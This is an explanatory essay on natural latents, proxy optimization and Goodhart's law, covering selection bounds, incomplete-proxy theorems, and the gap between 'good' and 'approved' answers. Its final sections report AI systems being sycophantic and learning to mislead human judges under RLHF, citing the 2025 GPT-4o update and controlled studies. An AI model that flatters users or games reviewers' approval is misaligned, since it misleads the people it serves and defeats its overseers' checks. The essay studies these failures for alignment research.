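How close a search comes to the bound depends on whether it gains, directly or by accident, from cases where the readouts disagree. Each of the four searches below keeps about one in 56 of Carol's experiments.

| What the search keeps | How often the two medians disagree |
|---|---|
| Experiments chosen for an unrelated reason, such as the date | 1.8% |
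| Experiments with the most heads in the first batch | Almost never |
| Experiments with the narrowest majority of heads in the first batch | About 34% |
| Experiments in which the first median is heads and the second tails, or the reverse | 100% |

The first search selects neither for nor against disagreement, so the rate of disagreement doesn't change. The second search optimizes the proxy strongly, and agreement improves. It keeps only first batches with roughly 983 heads or more, and a coin that produces such a batch will also give a majority of heads in the second batch. Strong optimization by itself does no harm here, because both readouts work well for a coin with an extreme bias.

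The third search is more worrying, because nobody designed it to find disagreements. If coins cost more the more they favour heads, and a buyer pays a fixed sum for any coin whose first batch has a majority of heads, a seller who wants to keep costs down will look for coins that barely pass. Their first batches have between 501 and 518 heads, and in about a third of those cases the second batch goes the other way. The rate of disagreement has risen nineteenfold, though the seller has never looked at a second batch. A pass mark is often combined with a penalty for exceeding it, which draws a search towards the cases where the readouts are least reliable.

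The fourth search needs to know both results, or to benefit from a difference between them. It corresponds to a planner that wants the reading to differ from the actual state of the world. The hot grid is close to this case. The planner doesn't care whether distant blocks match, but flipping the whole grid takes more effort than flipping a corner that can point up by itself.

The p/q bound covers only selection from cases that already occur, and a planner that builds new cases can do worse. If the engineer's records include no hot grids, the measured rate of disagreement is near zero, the fraction of cases the planner has moved to is zero, and the bound gives no information. She would need to know some of the physics of magnets to rule out trouble.

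### Errors that cannot be removed

Latents with no error, for which p is zero, are rarely possible, as two essays from 2026 show. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) considers two bits that are equal except that, in one case in 100, a fresh coin flip replaces the second. Knowing one bit still provides 0.955 of a possible 1 bit of information about the other, but because of the noise, no variable except a constant can be worked out with certainty from each bit alone.

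The follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), examines how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be together. It considers two normally distributed views of the same thing, such as two camera feeds of one room. The redundancy error is the information about the concept that the second view adds to the first. If the concept explains everything the two views share, the redundancy error for each view can be up to half a bit, and it approaches half a bit as the views become nearly identical. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error, but for nearly identical views the larger of the two still can't go below about a fifth of a bit. The redundancy error vanishes only if the views are exactly the same.

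The biased die shows where the half bit comes from. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, equal in length, adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. Halving the variance gives her half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are.

So some disagreement will always remain for a search to find, but an error measured in bits does not show how much harm the disagreement does. In two batches of 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the shares of heads typically differ by about 0.02. A search that kept only the most extreme case in a million would find a difference of about 0.11. If the concept is the coin's bias, the planner gains little from that difference. If the concept is the median flip, the same small difference can change it from heads to tails. Much of the trouble in Carol's example therefore comes from rounding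 a continuous quantity to a yes-or-no answer, and a planner whose goal is a graded quantity would have less to exploit near any single threshold. The magnet is different because its concept is a single bit, and in a hot grid no finer version of that concept exists.

### Two observers who almost agree

The theorem on translating concepts has a related weakness because it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. If their predictions are only nearly the same, their natural latents may still differ substantially.

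Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that this is false, using the example of a message of one million random bits sent through a channel. Alice is almost sure the channel works, meaning the output equals the input, so her natural latent between the two is the message itself. Bob is almost sure the channel is broken and produces unrelated noise, so his natural latent is empty. Each still gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵.

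That small doubt keeps the KL divergence between their predictions to about 50 bits in either direction, so about 50 bits of evidence would move either of them to the other's view. Both latents satisfy the natural-latent conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet Alice's contains a million bits about the message and Bob's contains none. With a longer message and a suitably smaller doubt, the gap between the latents can grow exponentially relative to the divergence.

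The cold and hot grids have the same structure, with one bit at stake instead of a million. A planner only has to settle 50 independent yes-or-no choices in one particular way to exert 50 bits of optimization pressure. The average error of a billionth of a bit offers no protection against that much pressure, because the search can reach the one case in 10¹⁵ where the channel is in the other state.

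Wentworth and Lorell suggest three possible fixes. The first is to replace KL divergence with another measure of closeness, because a working channel and a broken one are intuitively very different even though the divergence is small compared with the message. They are reluctant to do this because KL divergence suits their goal of connecting the theory to thermodynamics. The second is to require that a natural latent remain natural after modest updates. The third is to build the theory on one true distribution of the environment that both observers try to learn, so that latents must be natural under that distribution rather than under each observer's beliefs.

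They made some progress on the second. For any distribution, they build a latent by drawing a fresh version of each part, given the values of the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's latents built this way still differ by about a million bits in how much they usually reveal. But Alice and Bob agree, to within roughly 100 bits, on what any particular value of the latent would imply about the message. In July 2024 they extended this result to all pairs of distributions, with a bound they call mediocre, which gets worse as the number of parts grows.

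They also point to a version of the theory that uses Solomonoff induction, replacing probabilities with the lengths of computer programs that reproduce the data. This version doesn't require the two agents to agree on predictions. One reader questioned whether it avoids the problem, since both agents still observe the same data. The objection seems right for optimization, because a planner acts to produce data that nobody has observed yet.

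Other commenters on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that the result was a defect. One argued that a short paper with a decisive experiment can and should change how neuroscientists model the whole brain. Another thought that concepts ought to shift at phase changes, but would feel more comfortable if such points were very rare. Rarity is a good reason for comfort for a passive observer, but it helps a planner only while the planner's optimization pressure is too weak to reach the rare cases.

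### Concepts that survive a change of mixture

The requirement that a latent survive changes can be made precise. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) proves that if a latent is natural under a weighted average of several distributions over the same variables, and stays natural when the weights change, then it is approximately natural under each distribution separately.

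The proof for redundancy is short. The error under the blend is at least the weighted average of the errors under the separate distributions, and no error is negative. So if distribution k has weight αₖ, its error εₖ satisfies

εₖ ≤ ε / αₖ

where ε is the error under the blend. This has the same form as p/q, with the weight of a regime in place of the fraction of cases a search keeps. The engineer's grids attain the bound exactly. The blend has a redundancy error of a thousandth of a bit, the hot regime has a weight of a thousandth, and the error in the hot regime is a full bit.

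Mediation is harder to prove, and the proof does need the latent to be robust. The latent is robust enough if a small change in the weights leaves the error unchanged to a first approximation. The guarantees are again weak for regimes with little weight.

A commenter restated the theorem as a finance example, and the reply endorsed it. In the example, a trading firm averages several models of share prices and finds that one summary, which it calls "market factors", makes the prices approximately independent and can be estimated from either half of the shares. If this remains true as the firm changes the weights on its models, each model must be using those market factors. If one model generates prices at random, giving it more weight will break the pattern.

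This suggests a test that an engineer could run on a candidate concept before any search. She reweights her data towards each rare regime she knows of and checks whether the error rises. If the candidate is the consensus direction, putting more weight on hot grids quickly raises the error, so she learns that a planner mustn't be able to heat the grid. A concept that passes the test is safe from a search that only shifts weight among those regimes. This property is stronger than naturalness under ordinary conditions, and closer to what a concept would need to resist Goodhart's law.

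The test checks only the regimes on its list, and a planner may create one that isn't there. None of these theorems covers interventions, though one reader of the channel example suggested measuring the distance between two models by whether they lead to similar actions. By that measure, a cold grid and a hot one would be far apart for an engineer who wants to set a magnet's direction, but identical for one who only wants to know its weight.

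## A summary that leaves out what people value

Heating the grid did harm because it made the consensus direction meaningless. But a planner can also do harm while its concept stays natural and its readout stays exact, if the concept leaves out something people care about.

A natural latent contains only what the parts of a system share, which makes it compact and easy for many observers to agree on. But people often value a thing for what is unique to it.

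### The purple lines and the three-legged dog

Wentworth and Lorell introduce natural latents with an art project. Alice covers a sheet of paper with random purple and green lines. She makes a copy, erases its purple lines and sends it to Bob, who adds his own random purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures because both pictures contain all of them and, once an observer knows them, Alice's purple lines don't help to predict Bob's.

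Suppose a collector loves Alice's picture for its purple lines and hires someone to restore it with a program that scores the result by how clearly the green lines show. Purple lines hide a little of the green lines they cross, so the program can raise the score by removing purple. The score is highest when no purple is left. The program measures the green lines correctly, and anyone looking for what the two pictures have in common would have chosen the same standard.

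The redundancy condition makes this loss unavoidable. Let Z be a detail of one part, X₁, that is independent of the other part, X₂, as Alice's purple lines are independent of Bob's picture. If Λ is a natural latent with redundancy error ε, then

I(Λ ; Z) ≤ I(X₂ ; Z) + H(Λ | X₂) ≤ 0 + ε

where I is mutual information. Whatever Λ reveals about Z has to come either through X₂, which reveals nothing about it, or through the small part of Λ that X₂ leaves uncertain. With the coins and the magnets, a smaller ε made a concept more trustworthy. Here it also means that the concept carries less information about the purple lines.

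Dogs are a less artificial example. Wentworth and Lorell first consider treating each dog as one part, but a particular dog might have three legs, and nobody could tell from that dog alone that dogs usually have four. So they use random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the parts, since any such set gives a decent estimate of the general properties of dogs. In their preferred mathematical version, an observer must be able to reconstruct the latent while ignoring any one part, so no single dog affects it.

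The latent can include the fact that a small share of dogs have three legs, but not which dogs they are. If a shelter replaced somebody's three-legged dog with a four-legged one, the general properties of dogs would stay the same, but the owner would have lost her dog.

The same thing can happen with people's health. Suppose a planner for a health service with a million residents tries to raise the average number of healthy years a resident can expect. A drug that gives one patient with a rare disease 30 more healthy years raises the average by 0.00003 years, or about 16 minutes. If residents' expected healthy years have a standard deviation of 20 years, an estimate of the average from a random half of the population is uncertain by about 10 days. The average is therefore a very good natural latent between random halves of the population, but the effect of the patient's treatment is too small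 to detect in such an estimate.

A planner that stops paying for her drug and spends the money on check-ups for everyone else may well raise the average without tampering with any data. Some people would defend that choice because the money does more good elsewhere. But if the residents also want a service that doesn't abandon its patients, the average leaves out something they value, and a planner that searches harder for ways to raise it will find more patients like her to drop.

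### Why an optimizer uses up what its goal omits

The examples so far show that the omitted thing has no protection. They don't show that a planner will necessarily damage it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which it will. Their model has a person who wants to improve the world and a robot that can change it:

- The state of the world consists of L attributes. The person's utility, meaning how good the state is for them, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
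- Resources are limited. A cost that also rises with every attribute must stay within a budget, so at some point more of one thing means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor that it can't go below.
- The robot's proxy rises with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L, and ignores the rest.
- The robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as the budget allows, and the person knows nothing else about how it will behave.

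Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores is at its floor in that state. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy and spend the freed budget on an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the final state could not have been the maximum.

A planner whose goal depends only on a natural latent fits this model if the latent fixes some of the attributes people value and leaves others open. If the planner has a use for the resources that maintain the omitted attributes, it can damage them without misreading anything or having any interest in them.

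An attribute at its floor needn't be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem therefore adds a condition on utility and the budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider all the states that fit the budget and reach at least a given level of utility, ignoring the floors. For every such level, they require this set to be compact, which roughly means that it has limits in every direction and includes its own edges. Moving far enough in any direction from a state in the set must then lead to a state that exceeds the budget or falls below the given level of utility.

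They prove that this condition holds exactly when any incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. For any utility level, however low, the robot will eventually end up at or below it, provided an ignored attribute has a low enough floor. The proof resembles the earlier one. Compactness ensures that one of the acceptable states has the highest proxy value. If the floor is low enough, the robot can exceed that value by lowering the ignored attribute further and using the freed resources to raise the proxy. Every state with a proxy value above that maximum is unacceptable.

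Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents people's limited attention and limited page space. Because well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the designers optimize revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the result of optimizing each possible pair of attributes, and every pair eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

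### Housing and clean water

An example with two goods shows the turning point more exactly. A town has a budget of 10 to divide between housing and clean water, and neither can go below zero. The true value to the residents is

V = √housing + √water

so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The town starts with 2 units of each, leaving 6 units of the budget unspent, and gives a planner a proxy that counts only housing.

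| State | Housing | Clean water | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Planner has spent the unused budget | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Planner has moved one unit from water to housing | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Planner has moved the last unit | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Best possible division | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

While there is unused money, the planner can build more houses without giving up anything the residents care about, and value rises by half. After that, every house takes money from the water supply. Moving the first unit adds 0.17 to the value of housing and subtracts 0.41 from the value of water, while moving the last adds 0.16 and subtracts 1.00. The proxy rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy couldn't tell when the planner began to do harm. The order in the table also assumes that the planner spends the unused money first. The model would allow a planner to cut the water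 supply on the first day, and only the final state is certain.

At (10, 0) the residents are still slightly better off than at the start, because neither water nor value can fall below zero. To see the unlimited damage of the second theorem, suppose the planner can push water below zero by letting builders dump waste in the river, which saves money for more housing. Suppose also that each good contributes −e^(−amount) to value instead of its square root, so that each further unit of pollution does more harm than the last. The harm is then limited only by how far water can fall. Value starts at −0.27 and ends at −2.7 if water can fall to −1, at −20 if it can fall to −3, and at −148 if it can fall to −5.

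Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study ways to avoid this, such as making the robot leave every ignored attribute as it found it. In the town, a planner with this restriction would stop at (8, 2), which achieves 95% of the best possible value. However, someone has to specify a large and partly unknown set of things for the robot to leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

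Their other approach has people revise the proxy as the world changes. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which gives up ignored attributes only to obtain more of the ones in the proxy. The person then picks the attributes with the highest sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of extra cost. At (8, 2), water has twice the sensitivity of housing, so the person should switch the proxy to water before the planner moves another unit. If the person instead picks both the most and the least sensitive attributes in each round, and everything else is held constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

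### Conditions that do better than compactness

The philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail.

Neth thinks the second theorem is too weak in one respect, because it establishes only that utility would fall if some floor were low enough. In his example, the true utility is the sum of two features, x and y, the proxy counts only x, and a budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. Compactness holds. If the world starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, maximizing the proxy takes it to about (4.25, 0), a small improvement. If it starts at (3, 3), the same process reduces utility from 6 to about 4.25.

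He also finds the condition too strong in another respect, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If utility has a lower limit, every state counts as acceptable at a low enough level. The set in question is then every state that fits the budget, ignoring the floors, and it has no lower bound. But a proxy can fail even when there is a worst possible outcome. In the town with its square roots, value never goes below zero, yet maximizing housing still loses a quarter of the value the residents had at (8, 2).

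Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature the proxy ignores is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy pushes all ignored features to their floors, so it can't reach any of these states. Actual Balance requires that some ignored feature starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with this feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

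The town satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best division includes 5 units of water. It doesn't satisfy Actual Balance, because the proxy leads to a value of 3.16, which is more than the starting value of 2.83. If the town had started with 3 units of each good, its starting value would have been 3.46 and Actual Balance would have held. Neth calls the difference in value between the best state and the state the proxy leads to the "ideal proxy loss", which here is 1.31. The "actual proxy loss" is the difference between the starting value and the value the proxy leads to. Here it is −0.33, a small gain. The town should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.31 in value to measure and pursue what its residents want, even though using the crude proxy is better than doing nothing.

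These conditions also assume less about value. Compactness needs a numerical utility scale like the ones in decision theory, while Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance needs only a fact about which states are best. Neth notes that the features can stand for the well-being of different people, and he justifies Minimal Balance by imagining the features as parties who bargain over resources. A fair bargain wouldn't leave everyone the proxy omits with the minimum. In the case of the patient with the rare disease, someone can accept this without knowing how to compare her 30 years with other people's check-ups.

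Neth is sceptical of the remedies. Changing the proxy in the way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He thinks it more realistic to stop optimizing when things seem to be getting worse, though he points out that harm may come late or have other causes. Like the original theorems, his conditions describe where optimization ends, and don't show how soon the damage begins without further assumptions.

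The model's assumption about tradeoffs matters at least as much as the one about utility. It assumes that every attribute always competes with every other, so cutting an ignored one always frees resources the planner can use elsewhere. That isn't true of every good. If builders need clean water to mix concrete, a planner that maximizes housing will protect some of the water supply for that purpose. An omitted good is safest when the planner can't achieve its goal without it, and the definition of a natural latent doesn't guarantee that.

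### Are the things people care about natural?

Defenders of natural abstractions can reply that the examples use the wrong parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell emphasize that different parts have different natural latents. A wooden chair's position and orientation are natural latents over its pieces, as the solidified gas's are, but the chair's shape is also a natural latent over time, since anyone can observe it on any day.

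Whether a detail belongs to the latent depends on how the world is divided into parts. The purple lines are noise when the parts are Alice's picture and Bob's, but they belong to the latent when the parts are photographs of Alice's picture from different days, because every photograph contains them. Similarly, the number of legs on a particular dog is a latent over photographs of that dog, and a patient's illness is a latent over its many symptoms. A goal could then combine several latents, such as the average health of the population and the health of each patient.

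The way people learn words provides some support for this reply. Wentworth and Lorell point out that there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for deciding whether a one-megabyte image contains a dog. Picking out an arbitrary rule would take around 2^8,000,000 labelled examples, but people usually learn what others mean by "dog" from one to five. They must already have noticed most of the pattern, and other people must have noticed the same one. If so, many of the things people can name and ask for, including the things they value, are probably natural abstractions. The argument is more convincing for dogs than for dignity, whose meaning people dispute even after a lifetime of examples.

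Wentworth distinguishes between human values and the inputs to human values, by which he means the things people care about. Liberty is plausibly one such input, and two people can share the concept but disagree about why liberty matters or how much security they would give up for it. He thinks his essay "Alignment By Default" communicated this distinction poorly. When a writer said he was about 70% confident that systems trained to predict the world would learn a simple representation of human values, Wentworth replied that the figure was instead his probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. He had since raised it to at least 85%.

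He has called himself agnostic about whether human values are a natural abstraction. The counterargument he takes most seriously is that values can differ widely between cultures. He guesses, without much confidence, that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural than human values as a whole, but accepts that the human versions may be specific to a world made up mostly of human minds. Sceptics add that evolution could have achieved what kindness achieves in many other ways, so an alien or an AI might never form the concept on its own.

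Part of this dispute comes from two senses in which a concept can be natural, which one commenter illustrated with shapes. Most civilizations would come up with the idea of a sphere, but hardly any would think of the exact shape of a human body unless they had met humans. After meeting them, any observer would find that concept useful. Human values might be natural in this weaker sense, as a concept that anyone who studies people will form. The commenter thought this would be enough for retargeting a search, though people's preferences are messy and there may be several valid ways to summarize them.

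A critic of the whole approach imagined a world model with only two states, "good" and "bad". Its users all agree to make the world good, but they may disagree completely about which real situations count as good, in which case their agreement achieves nothing. Disagreements of this kind are easier to settle for inputs than for values, since two people who differ about how much a park is worth can still both see whether the park is there.

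Wentworth's 85% is a personal estimate, not an experimental result. Even if it is right, it covers only part of what the reply depends on.

### What a combination of latents has to include

Someone has to list the right latents, and the theorem still applies to whatever the list omits. The harm from an omission depends on whether the other goods can make up for it. Suppose value is the sum of the square roots of twenty goods. A planner who divides the whole budget evenly among nineteen of them still gets about 97% of the best possible value. But if value is the product of the twenty goods, the same omission reduces it to zero. People who expect an incomplete goal to be catastrophic are in effect assuming that some omitted good is indispensable, or that it can become very bad.

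The proxy also has to combine the features in the right form, and knowing the features isn't enough to determine that form. If the town's proxy is 2√housing + √water, housing counts for twice as much as it should, but the planner ends at (8, 2) and still achieves 95% of the best value. If the proxy is housing + 0.99 × water, the weights are almost perfect, but the planner spends everything on housing (10, 0), because a straight sum has no diminishing returns and even a tiny difference in weight decides the whole allocation. Neth mentions proxies of this kind as a separate problem from omission, since they include every feature but simplify how the features combine.

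Getting the trade-offs roughly right, including the point at which people want no more of one thing at the expense of another, requires learning something about human values, on which Wentworth is agnostic. The reply is therefore strongest for limited tasks, where a few natural concepts cover most of what matters and people can hold the rest of the world fixed. For a planner that can reallocate a whole society's resources, the reply depends on a complete list of what people value and a good rule for combining the items. Evidence that the inputs are natural doesn't directly show that the list is complete or that the rule is good. Even for a single item, somebody still has to make sure that the planner gets the intended concept and not a similar one that is just as natural.

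## "Good" and "looks good" as equally natural concepts

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay introducing the green and purple lines argued that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems superficially good but is actually bad" is one too. This matters for alignment because an engineer who looks inside a model has to separate "good" from every possible mixture of the two.

Mixtures are a problem because Wentworth and Lorell care only about the information a latent carries. For an ideal gas, temperature and pressure carry the same information as pressure and density, so either pair can serve as the latent. Now suppose a model can sort answers to users' questions into good ones, misleading ones (which look good but are bad) and plainly bad ones, and assume for simplicity that every good answer looks good. This sorting contains both the concept "good", which covers the first group,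 and the concept "approved", which covers the first two. Even a perfect translation of the sorting into human terms wouldn't determine which concept the planner should pursue.

Small differences in the mixture can decide the result. A score that gives 1 to good answers, 1.01 to misleading ones and 0 to the rest is almost identical to approval, but a planner that can produce either kind with equal effort will always produce the misleading kind.

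### Why agreement doesn't separate them

Approval passes the redundancy test. If 1,000 people review the same answers, one half's average verdict closely predicts the other's. Once an observer knows how popular an answer is overall, one half's verdicts barely help predict the other's. Approval is therefore a natural latent over groups of reviewers, just as a coin's bias is a natural latent over batches of flips.

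Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so "good" and "approved" can't both be natural over the reviewers' verdicts unless people never misjudge. "Good" has to be natural over something else. For a computer program, "works" is a latent over the many occasions on which people run it. An engineer whose only evidence is verdicts has unintentionally chosen parts over which approval is the natural concept. Hiring another 1,000 reviewers will measure approval more precisely but won't get closer to measuring "good", because the new reviewers are misled by the same answers.

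Convergence across networks doesn't favor "good" over "looks good" either. Separately trained networks that learn to predict what people write and do have to predict reviews, votes, purchases and thank-you notes, so they would probably all form a concept of what people approve of. They may even form it more reliably than "good", since people constantly record their approval in writing, while many errors go unnoticed and leave no record.

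According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a system that pursues human values would have to connect its goals to the same concepts that people use, and not merely keep track of "quoted human concepts". "What people call a diamond" is a quoted concept. A good model of the world needs both kinds, the quoted concept to predict what a jeweller will say and the unquoted one to predict whether the stone will scratch a sapphire. An engineer who finds a diamond concept in many models therefore can't tell from that alone which of the two she has found.

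### Twenty answers out of a thousand

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers. Reviewers approve of 500 of them, of which 470 are good and 30 are misleading. The other 500 are bad and look bad. Approval and goodness agree on 97% of the answers. A search then keeps the 20 answers with the highest approval scores.

The p/q bound from the magnet example gives 0.03 / 0.02, which is more than 1, so all 20 could be misleading. The actual number depends on the approval scores of the misleading answers. The four middle rows of the table assume that the scores of the good and the misleading answers follow bell curves of equal width.

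| Scores of the misleading answers, compared with the good ones | Misleading answers among the 20 kept, on average |
|---|---|
| All lower | 0 |
| One standard deviation lower on average | 0.1 |
| The same on average | 1.2 |
| One standard deviation higher on average | 5.7 |
| Two standard deviations higher on average | 13 |
| All higher | 20 |

Harder selection can help or hurt, depending on how the misleading answers score. If they score one standard deviation higher on average than the others, they make up 16% of the top 100, 29% of the top 20 and 41% of the top 5. If they score one standard deviation lower, selecting harder gives the engineer better answers. An audit of randomly chosen answers would find the same 3% error rate in both cases.

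It is unclear which situation is more common. Honest mistakes may tend to score low because they often leave signs that reviewers notice, such as a step that doesn't quite follow. But a misleading answer has more ways to be appealing than a good one because it doesn't also have to be true. It can leave out caveats or agree with whatever the user already believes. This freedom should raise the scores of misleading answers when a search can write new answers instead of picking from a fixed batch, at least on questions where reviewers can't check the facts quickly.

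### Labels that are good enough and bad enough

In "Alignment By Default", Wentworth proposed further training on labels that people provide. Those labels contain mistakes, but he described how the model might still learn human values. If the labels are too poor, they don't point to human values at all. If they are too good and too plentiful, the model can work out the pattern in the mistakes, and the concept that fits best is then the labelling process. Between these extremes, the data might be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how people produced the labels.

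Wentworth himself doubted that such a window exists. He gave this route to alignment perhaps a 10 to 20% chance, even assuming that the model had a simple representation of human values. He thought the most likely failure was that developers would, through trial and error, optimize the system to look as though it worked.

The commenter who raised the objection about "good" suggested that the outcome might depend on the scale at which a network represents each concept. In training, the change to a weight is proportional to the activation that feeds into it, so a readout relies first on concepts with large activations. In *If a tree falls in the forest*, a collection of short posts, the LessWrong user tailcalled expresses the same hope that networks represent the concepts people care about at a larger magnitude than deceptive ones. Tailcalled compares this reliance on large activations to regression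 with a penalty on large weights, which also favours large inputs.

Differences in activation scale could create Wentworth's window. Suppose the network represents "good" with an activation of +3 or −3 and "approved" with +1 or −1. An engineer trains a readout, starting from zero, to predict approval on the 1,000 answers as a weighted sum of the two activations. The readout quickly learns a weight of about 0.29 for "good" and 0.09 for "approved". It then gives a misleading answer a score of about −0.8 and rejects it, even though the reviewers approved it. With further training, the errors on the 30 misleading answers move the weights to 0 for "good" and 1 for "approved", and the readout then reproduces approval exactly.

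In this model, the readout starts to accept misleading answers after about 18 times as much training as the early phase takes, so an engineer who stops between those two points gets the better concept. If the two concepts have equal activations, there is no such window, because the readout accepts misleading answers from the start. The argument therefore depends on a ratio of scales, which an engineer would have to measure for the concepts she cares about.

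The commenter guessed that a concept's scale grows with the number of training examples it helps predict. If so, experiments on "weak-to-strong generalization", which train a strong model on a weaker model's labels to see whether it can outperform its teacher, may be too encouraging. The strong model has never trained on text that the weaker one generated, so a concept of its teacher's mistakes would have been of little use in training. Commercial models, by contrast, train on an enormous amount of human writing before humans label their answers, so they may represent human approval at a large scale.

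### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate each response and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory.

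Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in the evaluations it used to decide on a release, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published model guidelines discourage it. OpenAI released the model based on the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions.

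The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's checks were less independent than they appeared, because the user ratings in training and the A/B tests both measured whether people liked the responses. A model that learned to please users would do well on both. The expert testers' judgments were closer to a different kind of measurement, and they disagreed with the other results. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

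In its first statement, quoted in the OpenAI community forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests that "approved" is several concepts, because a response that pleases someone today may annoy them after a month. Developers may therefore be able to close some of the gap between "good" and "approved" by asking people later.

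This case is still weak evidence about causes, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison that changed one reward signal at a time. The case also does not show whether the model represented "good" and "approved" separately.

Controlled experiments separate approval from correctness more cleanly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's judgements. The researchers gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems, then compared the verdicts with the known correct answers. After training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks, although nobody had trained them to deceive. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24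 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Judges with a whole day might have caught many of the errors.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested advice about personal conflicts, where there is no answer key. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its responses higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Someone who thinks the participants were in the right could dispute that the advice was bad, and any test of "good" that goes beyond checkable facts has this difficulty.

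### Concepts with fewer misleading twins

The commenter expected this problem to be easy for some concepts, such as "diamond", and much harder for others, such as "human values". Cubic zirconia looks like diamond, but it is over 60% denser and conducts heat poorly. Moissanite conducts heat well enough to pass many of the testers that jewellers bought to detect cubic zirconia, but it is slightly less dense than diamond and splits light into two rays. Other stones can pass any one of these tests, but it is very hard to find one that passes them all. None of the tests depends on anyone's opinion of the stone, so an engineer can combine them without measuring approval again.

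Most of the available tests for "good" depend on somebody's judgement. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation about whether there is a natural abstraction of "Good", the researcher davidad still argues that language models came to grasp the concept somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and no longer merely mirror human values. He accepts that models still often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in exams. The other speaker thinks that neither people nor models have found such a concept, because models give contradictory moral answers depending on how the user phrases the question.

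Davidad says his confidence returned over the past year because of his conversations with language models, and he concedes that this should make some people suspicious. He thinks question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture the concept at all, and that people with over 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. But a model that had learned only what thoughtful people approve of would also impress them in those two hours. His interlocutor adds that people stop using the models when the answers don't make sense to them, so the remaining enthusiasts are a selected group.

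Even if both concepts are present, an engineer can choose labels that tell them apart. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about learning the word "dog" from a few examples implies that a learner with only a few candidate concepts needs only a few labels. If the candidates are "good" and "approved", one correct label on a misleading answer is enough in principle. Only 3% of the 1,000 answers distinguish the two concepts, so an engineer who labelled answers at random would need 99 correct labels to have a 95% chance of including a misleading answer. If ordinary reviewers provide the labels, no number is enough, because they label the misleading answers as good.

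So she needs labels from people or procedures that the misleading answers don't fool. She could wait to see how the advice turned out, or give a few experts a week with each answer. She could also plant subtle errors in good answers, so that she knows which are bad without spotting the errors herself. The method that Daniels and colleagues used on the diamond and story tasks could help her choose which answers to check, since it trains two classifiers to disagree and so picks out answers where a careful check would be informative.

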